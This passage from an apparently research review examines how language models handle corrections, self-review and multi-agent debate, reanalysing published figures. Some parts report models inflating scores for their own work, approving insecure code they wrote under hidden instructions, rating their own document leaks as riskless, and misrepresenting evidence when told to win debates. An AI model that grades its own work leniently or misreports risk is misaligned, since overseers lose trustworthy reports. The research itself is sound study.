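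The researchers then planted one of the three answers in the chat history and had the user argue for another, running each of the six possible pairings ten times. GPT-5 mini chose 3.4 in 40 of the 60 runs, 3.7 in 20, and 4.4 in none. A model that always picked the better of the two answers would produce these totals, because 3.4 appears in four of the six pairings and 3.7 is the better answer in the other two. Such a model would score zero on the stubbornness index. GPT-5 mini couldn't find the best answer by itself at this setting, but it apparently recognised that answer when it saw the argument for it.

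GPT-4.1 nano also chose 4.4 every time when asked directly, but in the conversations it divided its 60 choices almost evenly among the three options. Always agreeing with the user or always keeping the planted answer would have produced similar totals. To tell these two behaviors apart, a tester has to compare each choice with both the planted answer and the user's, as the paper's indices do.

Both experiments used questions with a short list of answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a larger and a smaller model revised whole responses, with and without feedback on what was wrong. In 2,000 synthetic cases, the researchers had introduced one of four kinds of fault. Another 1,000 cases used naturalistic data. A judge decided whether each revision had resolved the issue.

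| Cases | Model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Synthetic | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Naturalistic | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Naturalistic | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

The column without feedback shows how often a model finds and fixes the fault by itself. On the naturalistic data, feedback reduced the smaller model's unresolved issues from 74% to 47% and the larger model's from 30% to 11%. The paper concludes that smaller models benefit far more from feedback, which is true in percentage points. But the larger model had fewer unresolved issues to begin with, and feedback removed nearly two thirds of them, compared with just over a third for the smaller model. By this measure, the larger model made better use of the feedback.

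This is good evidence that models act on most valid feedback when they can. The remaining 11% is an upper limit on how often the larger model ignored feedback in a single revision, since some of those failures may have been unsuccessful attempts to comply. The questions left at the end of Jiang and colleagues' experiment were still unresolved after several rounds of correction, so they show how persistent the failure can be, but not how often a user will encounter it.

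### Telling valid corrections from invalid ones

Readiness to accept corrections is useful only if a model can tell good ones from bad ones. jbarnes850 (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?*, tested this on six small open models with 969 questions about science and common sense. When a model's answer was wrong, it received a critique that identified a specific error and explained it. When the answer was right, it received a plausible critique that claimed to find an error where there was none. The measure of discrimination, *d*′, comes from signal detection theory:

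*d*′ = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the model revised, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers it revised. *Z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A model that revises right and wrong answers equally often scores zero, whether it revises almost always or almost never.

| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers revised after a valid critique | Right answers revised after an invalid critique | *d*′ |
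|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 47% | 99% | 82% | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59% | 99% | 87% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 69% | 96% | 52% | 1.65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79% | 92% | 36% | 1.79 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72% | 93% | 38% | 1.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 78% | 64% | 10% | 1.64 |

Five of the models revised nearly every wrong answer after a valid critique. Gemma 4 26B-A4B kept 36% of its wrong answers, which makes it the clearest case of over-stubbornness in the group. It resisted 90% of invalid critiques, which contradicts the report's description of it as resisting valid and invalid critiques at roughly the same rate.

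Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen3.5 4B have almost the same *d*′, so they were about equally good at telling good critiques from bad ones, but they differed in how readily they changed their answers. A model can therefore be over-stubborn without being worse at recognising a good correction, and making it readier to change its answers would also make it abandon some right ones.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the user is right. Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B started with similar accuracy. Even if every wrong answer it revised had become correct, Qwen would have gained about 187 correct answers from the critiques and lost 277. Gemma would have gained up to 134 and lost 75. So Gemma, the more stubborn model, did better overall when every right answer received an invalid critique. If users had objected only to wrong answers, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen would probably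 have done better.

jbarnes850 attributes the difference between the two Gemma models to their architecture. The comparison cannot establish this, because the models also differ in total size and perhaps in training. There is a further reason for caution about the hit rates. The critiques come from an existing collection written about other models' answers, so a valid critique may not always have addressed the mistake that the tested model had made. None of the models reasoned before answering, and the report is a working paper by one author.

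Knowledge of the subject seems to help a model judge a critique. Qwen3.5 9B had a *d*′ of 2.29 on science questions and 1.35 on common-sense ones. A model can check a critique of a chemistry answer against established facts, but a critique of a guess about why somebody acted strangely is harder to refute.

The larger Qwen models, at least, were also more likely to keep a right answer when they were more confident in it. The 9B model gave up 22% of the right answers in which it was more confident and 51% of those in which it was less confident. For the 0.8B model, the figures were 81% and 83%. None of the four Qwen models deferred more often when it was more confident, so all four met the minimum requirement that *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls belief-consistency.

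A belief-consistent model can still be over-stubborn. The Qwen figures concern correct answers, where resistance is desirable, but Jiang and colleagues found that confident wrong answers were resistant to feedback. In both cases firmness rises with confidence, so whether it helps the user depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

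## Experiments in which a model reviews its own answer

A user who doubts an answer but doesn't know the right one can ask the model to check its work. The request adds no information about the question, so any improvement has to come from the model itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. It differs from retraction, which the model does without being asked.

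*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into three steps, which are detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake, and repairing it. For example, a model that has written 9677 = 13 × 745 must notice that something is wrong, find the false multiplication, and work out the right answer. If the model doesn't detect the error, the user sees the same thing as if it had refused to back down.

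### When the software knows which answers are wrong

Early studies reported that models improved their answers considerably by reviewing them. But in some studies, the software checked each answer against an answer key and ended the review as soon as the answer was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure with and without the key. The model answered, criticised its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds.

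| Model and questions | First answer right | After review, with the key | After two reviews, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the answer key is used to select which answers a model reviews, the model never reviews a right answer, so it cannot abandon one and its accuracy cannot fall. The gains may also require little insight. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that chose at random among the options it had not yet tried would correct about half of its wrong answers in two rounds, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 corrected.

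Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 75% of the mathematics problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Huang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

The fall in accuracy on common-sense questions is the opposite of stubbornness, and the paper suggests that the request for a review pushed GPT-3.5 towards another option. The wording of the request mattered less for GPT-4 Turbo. After two rounds in which it was asked only to verify its answer and explain, it had one fewer right answer out of 200 on each set of questions.

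Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, also separate a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones. Lee's rates of correcting (*c*) and caving (*k*) show why repeated review can make a good model less accurate. If both rates stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards *c*/(*c* + *k*), whatever its starting value. A model that corrects 10% of its wrong answers and abandons 5% of its right ones in each round approaches 67% accuracy. If it starts at 90%, the first review lowers its accuracy to 86.5%.

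### The same error in two places

A model may keep a wrong answer because it cannot find the mistake or because it does not look for one. To separate these cases, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In the simplest examples, the text states that 1 + 1 is 3. Harder ones contain multi-step mathematics with a planted mistake or a genuine mistake by a language model. The measure is

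blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. In a smaller test of commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in 99.7% of the simplest cases when the error was in the user's message and in 42.7% when it was in its own reply, a difference that lack of knowledge cannot explain.

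The two versions differ in the text's position in the conversation as well as its author. A model has to respond to a user's message, but it can stop if its own turn already contains a complete answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of these two differences. In Kumaran and colleagues' test with even numbers, a second prompt repeated the question, and Gemma changed about three quarters of the wrong answers presented as its own. Many of the failures in Tsui's experiment may therefore have occurred because the model never started checking its answer, rather than because it was defending it.

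The effect of adding "Wait" after the error supports this reading. The word forces the model to continue, and it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 12% to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached with reasoning on. But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, because writers often use it just before correcting themselves. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so the hint is always correct. Adding "Wait" to every answer would risk turning correct answers into wrong ones, as happened with other review prompts in Huang, Chen and colleagues' tests.

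### Training data as a cause

Tsui suggests this happens because models see too few corrections in training. In five datasets used to teach models to follow instructions, the median example contains no correction markers, such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Those examples are also much longer, which would raise the count even if corrections were no more frequent per page.

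Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On the school mathematics problems, the model recovered from 36% of the errors in its own reply, up from at most 3% before training. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model had evidently learned a general habit of checking. The result is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples created the blind spot, because training can remove a fault whatever its cause.

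The 64.5% figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Few models would answer that 1 + 1 is 3, so they easily recognise the mistake when a user makes it. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When these were moved into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch, since they may have overlooked others both in their own answers and in the user's message.

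### Whether stronger models correct fewer of their errors

Li gave three models 500 school mathematics problems and asked each to review the ones it got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Detected | Repaired in one review | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

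DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate model but repaired the smallest share of its errors after one round of review, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites this as a finding, but it is based on only five repairs out of 30. With three more, DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5. The gap is much larger after three rounds. However, Li gave the models only wrong answers to review, so these rates don't account for any right answers that the models would have changed to wrong ones during repeated review.

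The detection rates have a similar weakness, since a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. They do show that a model can repair errors it doesn't detect. Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 errors but detected only 15, so it must have fixed at least 28 by solving the problem again, without recognising the mistake when asked about it.

Li also had the models locate their mistakes and then gave them the location as a hint. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 15%, and Claude's from 29% to 13%. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but the paper's table shows DeepSeek improving from five repairs to eight. Since the hints came from the models, a wrong location may have directed them away from the real mistake.

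According to Li, stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic slips. The models classified their own errors for this analysis, and arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. The sample was probably tiny, since DeepSeek's share of misreadings is 44%, which matches four out of nine but no whole number out of 30.

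In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of whether strong models' errors are harder to catch. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions, and compared wrong solutions only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Qwen2.5 72B had written neither set, so it was not defending its own answers. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

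The weaker models' solutions more often contained visible faults, such as contradictions, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Problem difficulty had no clear effect on how often judges rejected wrong solutions, so the stronger models' errors are harder to catch because their solutions are more convincing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for newer models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in the work of the other two.

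Li's explanation is therefore plausible, although Li's own data barely support it. It may also be incomplete. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that as models get stronger, they become worse at checking their own solutions and better at checking those of other model families. Models also tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. A reviewer that reasons like the solver is likely to accept the same mistakes, and this could happen even in a new conversation, where it has no earlier answer to defend.

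### Scores that rise while the work stays the same

Some systems let a model criticise and rewrite its work many times, and use the model's own scores to decide which version to keep. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, compared models' scores for their own work with independent scores over ten rounds of revision. In one task, models translated from Yoruba into English and rated each translation from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors.

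One source sentence described mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4's first translation described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation called the rats "non-diabetic" but still said they had developed diabetes. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave its translation a perfect 0.

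On 50 sentences, GPT-4's scores were too high by an average of 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 points after ten rounds. For Gemini, the excess grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The human rater, a single graduate student, found no measurable improvement in the translations.

Part of the growth may come from the procedure, because the software kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. If the scores contain random error, this rule tends to select versions whose scores are too high by chance, even when the model has no preference for its own work. The scores were already too high before any revision, but a model that misunderstands a Yoruba sentence might overrate anyone's translation of it. Xu and colleagues found less bias in larger models and in models given accurate outside feedback.

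To control for the quality of the work, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same code or action when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation and when it appeared in the model's own turn. Unlike in Tsui's experiment, the model could not simply stop, because both versions asked for a rating.

GPT-5 rated its own code patches for a set of real software problems. When it rated them in a new conversation, a patch that passed the tests would score higher than one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was in its previous turn and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The decline came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches. In another test, models that had written insecure code because of hidden instructions were five times as likely to approve it in one of the self-review formats.

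Individual ratings sometimes reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 rated some leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just carried out the leak itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Explicitly telling a model that it had written a patch usually changed the score by less than half a point out of ten. This seems to conflict with the result of Kumaran and colleagues' ownership control, but in that control, listing the other model's accuracy as unknown may have mattered more than its name.

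The bias was usually much weaker for work that came from someone else. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's working and failing patches almost perfectly, even when the patches appeared in Claude's own earlier turn. Coherent continuation predicts no such difference, so this result counts against it as a full explanation. Khullar and colleagues think that models somehow recognise their own work. The bias did not always depend on such recognition, because some models also underrated the risk of computer actions that the experimenters had inserted.

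An easy remedy is to have the model review its work in a new conversation, where the text no longer appears as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this separation but does not directly measure the model's blind spot for errors in its own text.

### Newer models and reasoning

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested several review methods on later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reached a more favourable conclusion than Huang, Chen and colleagues. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer, raised average accuracy from 75% to 82% on competition mathematics and from 19% to 41% on GPQA. Another method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to 68% when the models had no outside tools. Each test set contained only about 100 questions.

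The gain on GPQA may not be evidence that self-criticism works. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and the models started below that. Something other than difficulty was probably lowering the first scores, perhaps the prompt or the answer format, and a second attempt could fix such a problem without any self-criticism. Huang, Chen and colleagues had found a similar case in a writing task that required certain words. Earlier work had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 82% and self-correction lowered it to 75%. In the newer benchmark, asking only for step-by-step reasoning worked as well as Self-Refine on school mathematics.

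Tie and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models gain little from extra review. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its developers used a reasoning model's output to train it. But QwQ, which does write out long reasoning, improved considerably on most of the question sets.

Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected errors in their own replies more often than errors in a user's message. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that planted errors did not affect Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on.

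Reasoning has helped less with errors that models make themselves. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating its own insecure code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of the reflection after a reasoning model's first candidate answer confirmed that answer, and usually less than 2% of it changed a wrong answer to a right one. That percentage includes reflection on answers that were already right, so it doesn't measure how often models correct their errors, but it suggests that most useful corrections happen before the first answer appears. Research on debate between models describes a related failure called degeneration of thought, in which a model that is confident in an answer stops producing new ideas when it reflects.

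A reasoning model checks its work before answering, so any errors left in the answer are ones it has already failed to correct. In a new conversation, nothing marks the answer as the model's own, but the model still tends to reason in the way that led to the error. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that training for reasoning can strengthen a model's preference for solutions like its own, and that a model from another family is often a better reviewer.

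## Experiments on debates between models

In multi-agent debate, several copies of one model, or several different models, answer a question, read each other's arguments and revise their answers. A vote or a judge then decides the result. Researchers proposed debate partly to correct over-stubbornness, but later experiments found that it can also lead a group to agree on a wrong answer.

### Degeneration of thought

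*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "degeneration of thought" for a confident model's failure to produce new ideas when it reflects.

In one of their questions, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. GPT-3.5 divided one circumference by the other and answered that the small circle turns three times. When asked to reflect, it said that it had used the correct formula. The right answer is four, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle whose radius is four times the small circle's.

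Liang and colleagues measured the effect by having the model reflect for five rounds and marking by hand whether each round disagreed with the one before. Disagreement was low, which they took as a sign that the model was sticking to wrong answers. Low disagreement alone doesn't show this, because a model that keeps a right answer doesn't disagree with itself either. It is stronger evidence on questions like the circle problem, which GPT-3.5 got right only 26% of the time.

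The proposed remedy was a debate between two copies of the model. One copy answers the question, and the other is told to disagree and give its reasons and its own answer. After each round, a third copy acts as judge and either picks an answer or lets the debate continue, for up to three rounds.

| Method | Counter-intuitive arithmetic | Translation of ambiguous words (human rating, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
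| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 26.0% | 3.14 |
| GPT-3.5, self-reflection | 27.5% | 3.43 |
| GPT-3.5, vote among several answers | 29.5% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, debate | 37.0% | 3.78 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 51.0% | 3.41 |

On the 200 arithmetic questions, debate raised the number of right answers from 52 to 74, while reflection raised it to 55. Some of this gain probably comes from the choice of questions, because when three quarters of the first answers are wrong, an opponent who objects to everything is usually right. But debate also helped on ordinary school mathematics, where accuracy was 70.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 73.8% with debate.

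Debate produced more varied translations than self-reflection, but it did not always correct the error. On a scale where 100 means no overlap in wording, the two translations in a debate scored 49.7 for difference, compared with 19.3 for a translation and its revision after self-reflection. The gap in error rates was much smaller, with the ambiguous phrase misread in 24.8% of translations with debate and 29.0% with self-reflection.

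Liang and colleagues also tested four instructions that asked for different degrees of disagreement. Some disagreement was necessary for good results, but telling the debaters to disagree on every point, which they did 98.8% of the time, did not produce the best translations. The researchers suspect that constant opposition makes the debate about winning. When they forced the debate to continue for a fixed number of rounds, translation quality was highest after the first round.

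### What a vote does without any argument

Many later systems have no judge and take the majority answer at the end. This affects accuracy even if nobody argues. Suppose three agents independently answer a question with two options, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

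For *p* = 0.6, this is 0.648, so the group does better than one agent. For *p* = 0.4, it is 0.352, so the group does worse. With five agents it drops further, to 0.317. Following the majority strengthens whichever answer the agents already tend to give, even if no agent is stubborn or persuaded by anyone. (With more than two options, wrong votes may split, which gives the right answer a better chance.)

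An average can hide this harm. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of a test's questions and 40% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A vote among three copies lowers accuracy on the harder half to 35.2%, but the average still rises to 62.4% because accuracy on the easier half rises to 89.6%.

The fair comparison for a debate is a vote on the agents' first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li made this comparison on seven benchmarks in *Debate or Vote* (2025) and found that voting alone accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate. In their mathematical model, the agents' beliefs form a martingale during the debate, so arguing does not change an agent's expected chance of being right.

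### How debate strengthens the first preference

In *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Jeong and colleagues (2025) studied the effect with games whose best moves are mathematically known. In Fibonacci Nim, two players take turns removing stones from a pile, and each may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. The researchers sampled 20 answers for a position to estimate how often a model chose each move, and compared these frequencies with those after three rounds of debate between copies of the model.

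Every move that a model chose more than half the time before the debate became more frequent afterwards, whether or not it was the best move. Oh and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. They explain it with a model of two agents in which *p*ₜ is the probability of a move after round *t* and *p*₀ its probability before the debate:

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ² + 2*p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ)*p*₀.

The first term covers the case where both agents propose the move. The second covers the case where only one does, and the move is then assumed to win with probability *p*₀. An argument's success therefore depends on how popular its conclusion was at the start, not on how good the argument is.

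If the best move starts with a probability of 0.4, its probability falls to 0.35 after one round, 0.31 after two and 0.26 after three. A move that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.65, 0.69 and 0.74. The first round of debate in this model is equivalent to a vote among three agents without any argument, because the equation reduces to 3*p*₀² − 2*p*₀³ when *t* is zero. The later rounds push the group further in the same direction.

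The equation fits the measurements with an average residual of −2.5%, but positive and negative errors can cancel and make such an average look small. With more than two possible moves, the probabilities it gives do not add up to one. If one move starts at 0.4 and two others start at 0.3 each, the equation predicts that the first will decline, even though it is the most popular.

A group's entrenchment is different from stubbornness in its members. In one game of Nim, an agent proposed the best move, but the group settled on a worse move that most agents preferred. For the majority to grow in a case like this, an agent has to give up the right answer, which is capitulation. He et al. found that debate reduced entrenchment on some questions, but their score measures something different, namely whether a belief shifts predictably from one step to the next.

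Oh and colleagues separate two causes of entrenchment: the model's initial bias towards a bad move, and the similarity of the agents, which means the same arguments persuade them all. The initial bias matters more in their equation, because a right move that starts below 0.5 can never recover.

### Groups that conform

A debate can end with the same wrong answer whether an agent refuses to change its answer or the group conforms. The two problems need opposite remedies, because making agents more open to objections would reduce stubbornness but worsen conformity.

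Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, mainly found conformity. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Each result is the average of five runs of 100 questions.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
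| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the differences are no larger than the standard errors of about two points, but most of the larger ones are drops in accuracy.

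Agents abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The fewer other agents shared a right answer, the more likely an agent was to abandon it. This pattern suggests social pressure, but some of the switching could be reasonable. Suppose an agent that is right 75% of the time sees two equally accurate, independent agents choose the other of two options. Its confidence in its own answer should fall to 25%, and it should switch. If the other two are right only 57% of the time, its confidence should fall only to 63%, and it should keep its answer. The agents in the experiment did not know how accurate the others were. Agents that no other agent agreed with may also have been less confident at the start, because the question was hard.

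The prompt probably encouraged conformity, since it told the agents to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and asked for an updated answer. Wynn and colleagues also tried a prompt that promised the agents a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise their payoff. With this prompt, agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

Most agents that started with a wrong answer also ended with a wrong answer, but it may have been a different one, so this result does not measure over-stubbornness.

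Longer debates similarly correct some answers and spoil others. In *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each playing a different expert, discussed questions for seven turns and voted after each. Judging by the table of results, the group was right on about 675 of 1,119 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, after the first turn. By the last turn, it had switched to a wrong answer on 97 of these (14%) and to the right answer on 45 of the other 444 (10%). At these rates, further debate lowers the accuracy of any group that starts above about 41%.

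In 99% of the debates, the agents first reached agreement within two turns, so often nobody was left to argue for a different answer. The low correction rate therefore does not show that individual agents defended their answers. In one example, an agent playing an English instructor made a logical error and the others accepted it without question. Eight experts read 170 of the debates that got worse and most often attributed the decline to a lack of progress (35% of cases) or poor feedback (26%).

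### Debaters told to win or to agree

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) observed that some debaters refused to change their positions while others conformed, on the same tasks. Pairs of models had to decide whether an answer by GPT-4 contained a mistake. In competitive debates, each model defended an assigned verdict before a judge. In consensus-seeking debates, the models revised their answers towards agreement. The researchers also designed a collaborative version, in which debaters add missing evidence and concede correct points.

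The table gives average F2 scores from the main experiment. F2 combines the share of mistakes the system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to catching mistakes. The first model in each pair also served as the judge in the competitive and collaborative debates.

| Models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
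| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

In the competitive debates, models misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, such as calling an answer "fundamentally flawed". An independent rater found that these debates had the largest share of claims contradicted by the evidence. Inventing support for a wrong verdict resembles hallucination snowballing, but here the model had been told which side to defend. The result shows how an assigned role can make a model keep defending a wrong answer, but it is little evidence of whether a model sticks to an answer it chose itself.

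The scores also exaggerate the damage to the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. F2 favors judges that flag many answers. If 60% of the answers contained mistakes, a judge that flagged every answer would score 88. The competitive debates scored low mainly because the judge missed many mistakes, and some of this drop may have occurred because the judge was less willing to flag answers.

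Consensus-seeking debates worked well when the two models were about equally good. When one was much weaker, the result was closer to the average of the pair, because the stronger model gave up correct judgements to agree. Chen and colleagues also found that when the two models started with different verdicts, which verdict won had little to do with which was correct.

They support their design with game theory. A competitive debater gains only if the judge accepts its side, so there is always an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the judge ignores them. But the formal comparison assumes the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for collaborative debate. It also assumes that collaborative debaters want to be informative, which prompting can't guarantee. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the collaborative design than the proofs.

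Confidence can also rise on both sides of a debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 policy debates among ten models and asked each side to state its chance of winning privately. The average rose from 72.9% at the start to 83% by the final round, although two opponents' chances cannot add up to more than 100%. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their stated confidence still rose to 57.1%.

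A rational debater might become more confident after a good round, but its opponent should then become less confident. If both become more confident, this suggests that each gave its own arguments too much weight. These models were also defending assigned sides, so the numbers measure how confident they were of winning, not how confident they were that a claim was true. A later section covers escalation in groups of models that make investments.

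### Debaters that keep their answers

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models hold on to answers they chose themselves. Three versions of GPT-5.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and Thinking Machines' Inkling debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Each model first answered alone. In each later turn, it wrote a reply, stated how far it agreed with the other side, and gave its current answer.

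Qian varied the tone of the instructions. Under friendly instructions, 71 to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the message they answered. Under hostile instructions, which told the models to stress-test each position, the share fell to 10 to 19%. But the tone hardly affected the models' final choices, which matched their first choices in 92 to 97% of cases.

Some of this stability is unsurprising, because the debaters often agreed from the start. Even without any instruction about tone, they reported strong agreement in most replies. Qian therefore ran 300 further tests in which one debater was privately told to oppose the other's central conclusion. The other debater changed its choice in 7.7% of these tests, compared with 6.4% without such an order. The opposing arguments lowered Qwen's rating of its own earlier statement from 6.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but barely changed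 Inkling's.

The GPT-5.6 debaters switched answers in all 35 cases where they strongly agreed with a reply that had partly disagreed with them. In groups with models from different developers, debaters switched in 11 of 20 such cases. Keeping the answer in the other nine was not necessarily inconsistent, since a debater can accept an objection to one of its reasons and still hold the same view.

The models' own earlier answers seem to have affected their confidence more than the debate did. Qian measured the probabilities that Qwen and Inkling gave to their chosen option. Qwen's probability was 45.9% when the conversation contained only the question and 93.0% once it also contained Qwen's first answer. Inkling's rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. After that, the probabilities changed little, even when the other debater disagreed.

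This looks like the rise in confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found when Gemma could see its own answer, but it could have other causes. Qwen and Inkling reasoned before choosing their answers, but Qian switched reasoning off to read the probabilities, so the visible answer gave the models the result of reasoning they could not otherwise use. The later input also included the other debater's first answer, which often matched their own.

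None of the questions has a right answer, so Qian's results show persistence, not over-stubbornness. They also do not establish that newer models resist more than the ones Wynn and colleagues tested, because the tasks and prompts were different. A model that keeps its opinion on education might still change its answer to an arithmetic problem.

### When mixed models help

Different models tend to make different mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a judge that always chose the right answer when either model had it would have removed 18 to 77% of the better model's errors. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) reports that mixing model families is the main source of improvement in some systems, but that mismatched abilities can cause problems.

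Wynn and colleagues' results show how large those problems can be. After debate, mixed groups that included GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o mini alone in only one of 15 results, by 1.4 points. Debate raised the general knowledge score of the group with one of each model from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%. Someone who knows which model is best would usually get better answers by asking only that model.

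Collaborative debate made better use of the differences. Over ten repeated runs, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.5 together, compared with 81.0 for GPT-4o mini alone. Adding the much weaker Mistral Small raised Llama's score by 2.5 points but lowered GPT-4o mini's by 1.5.

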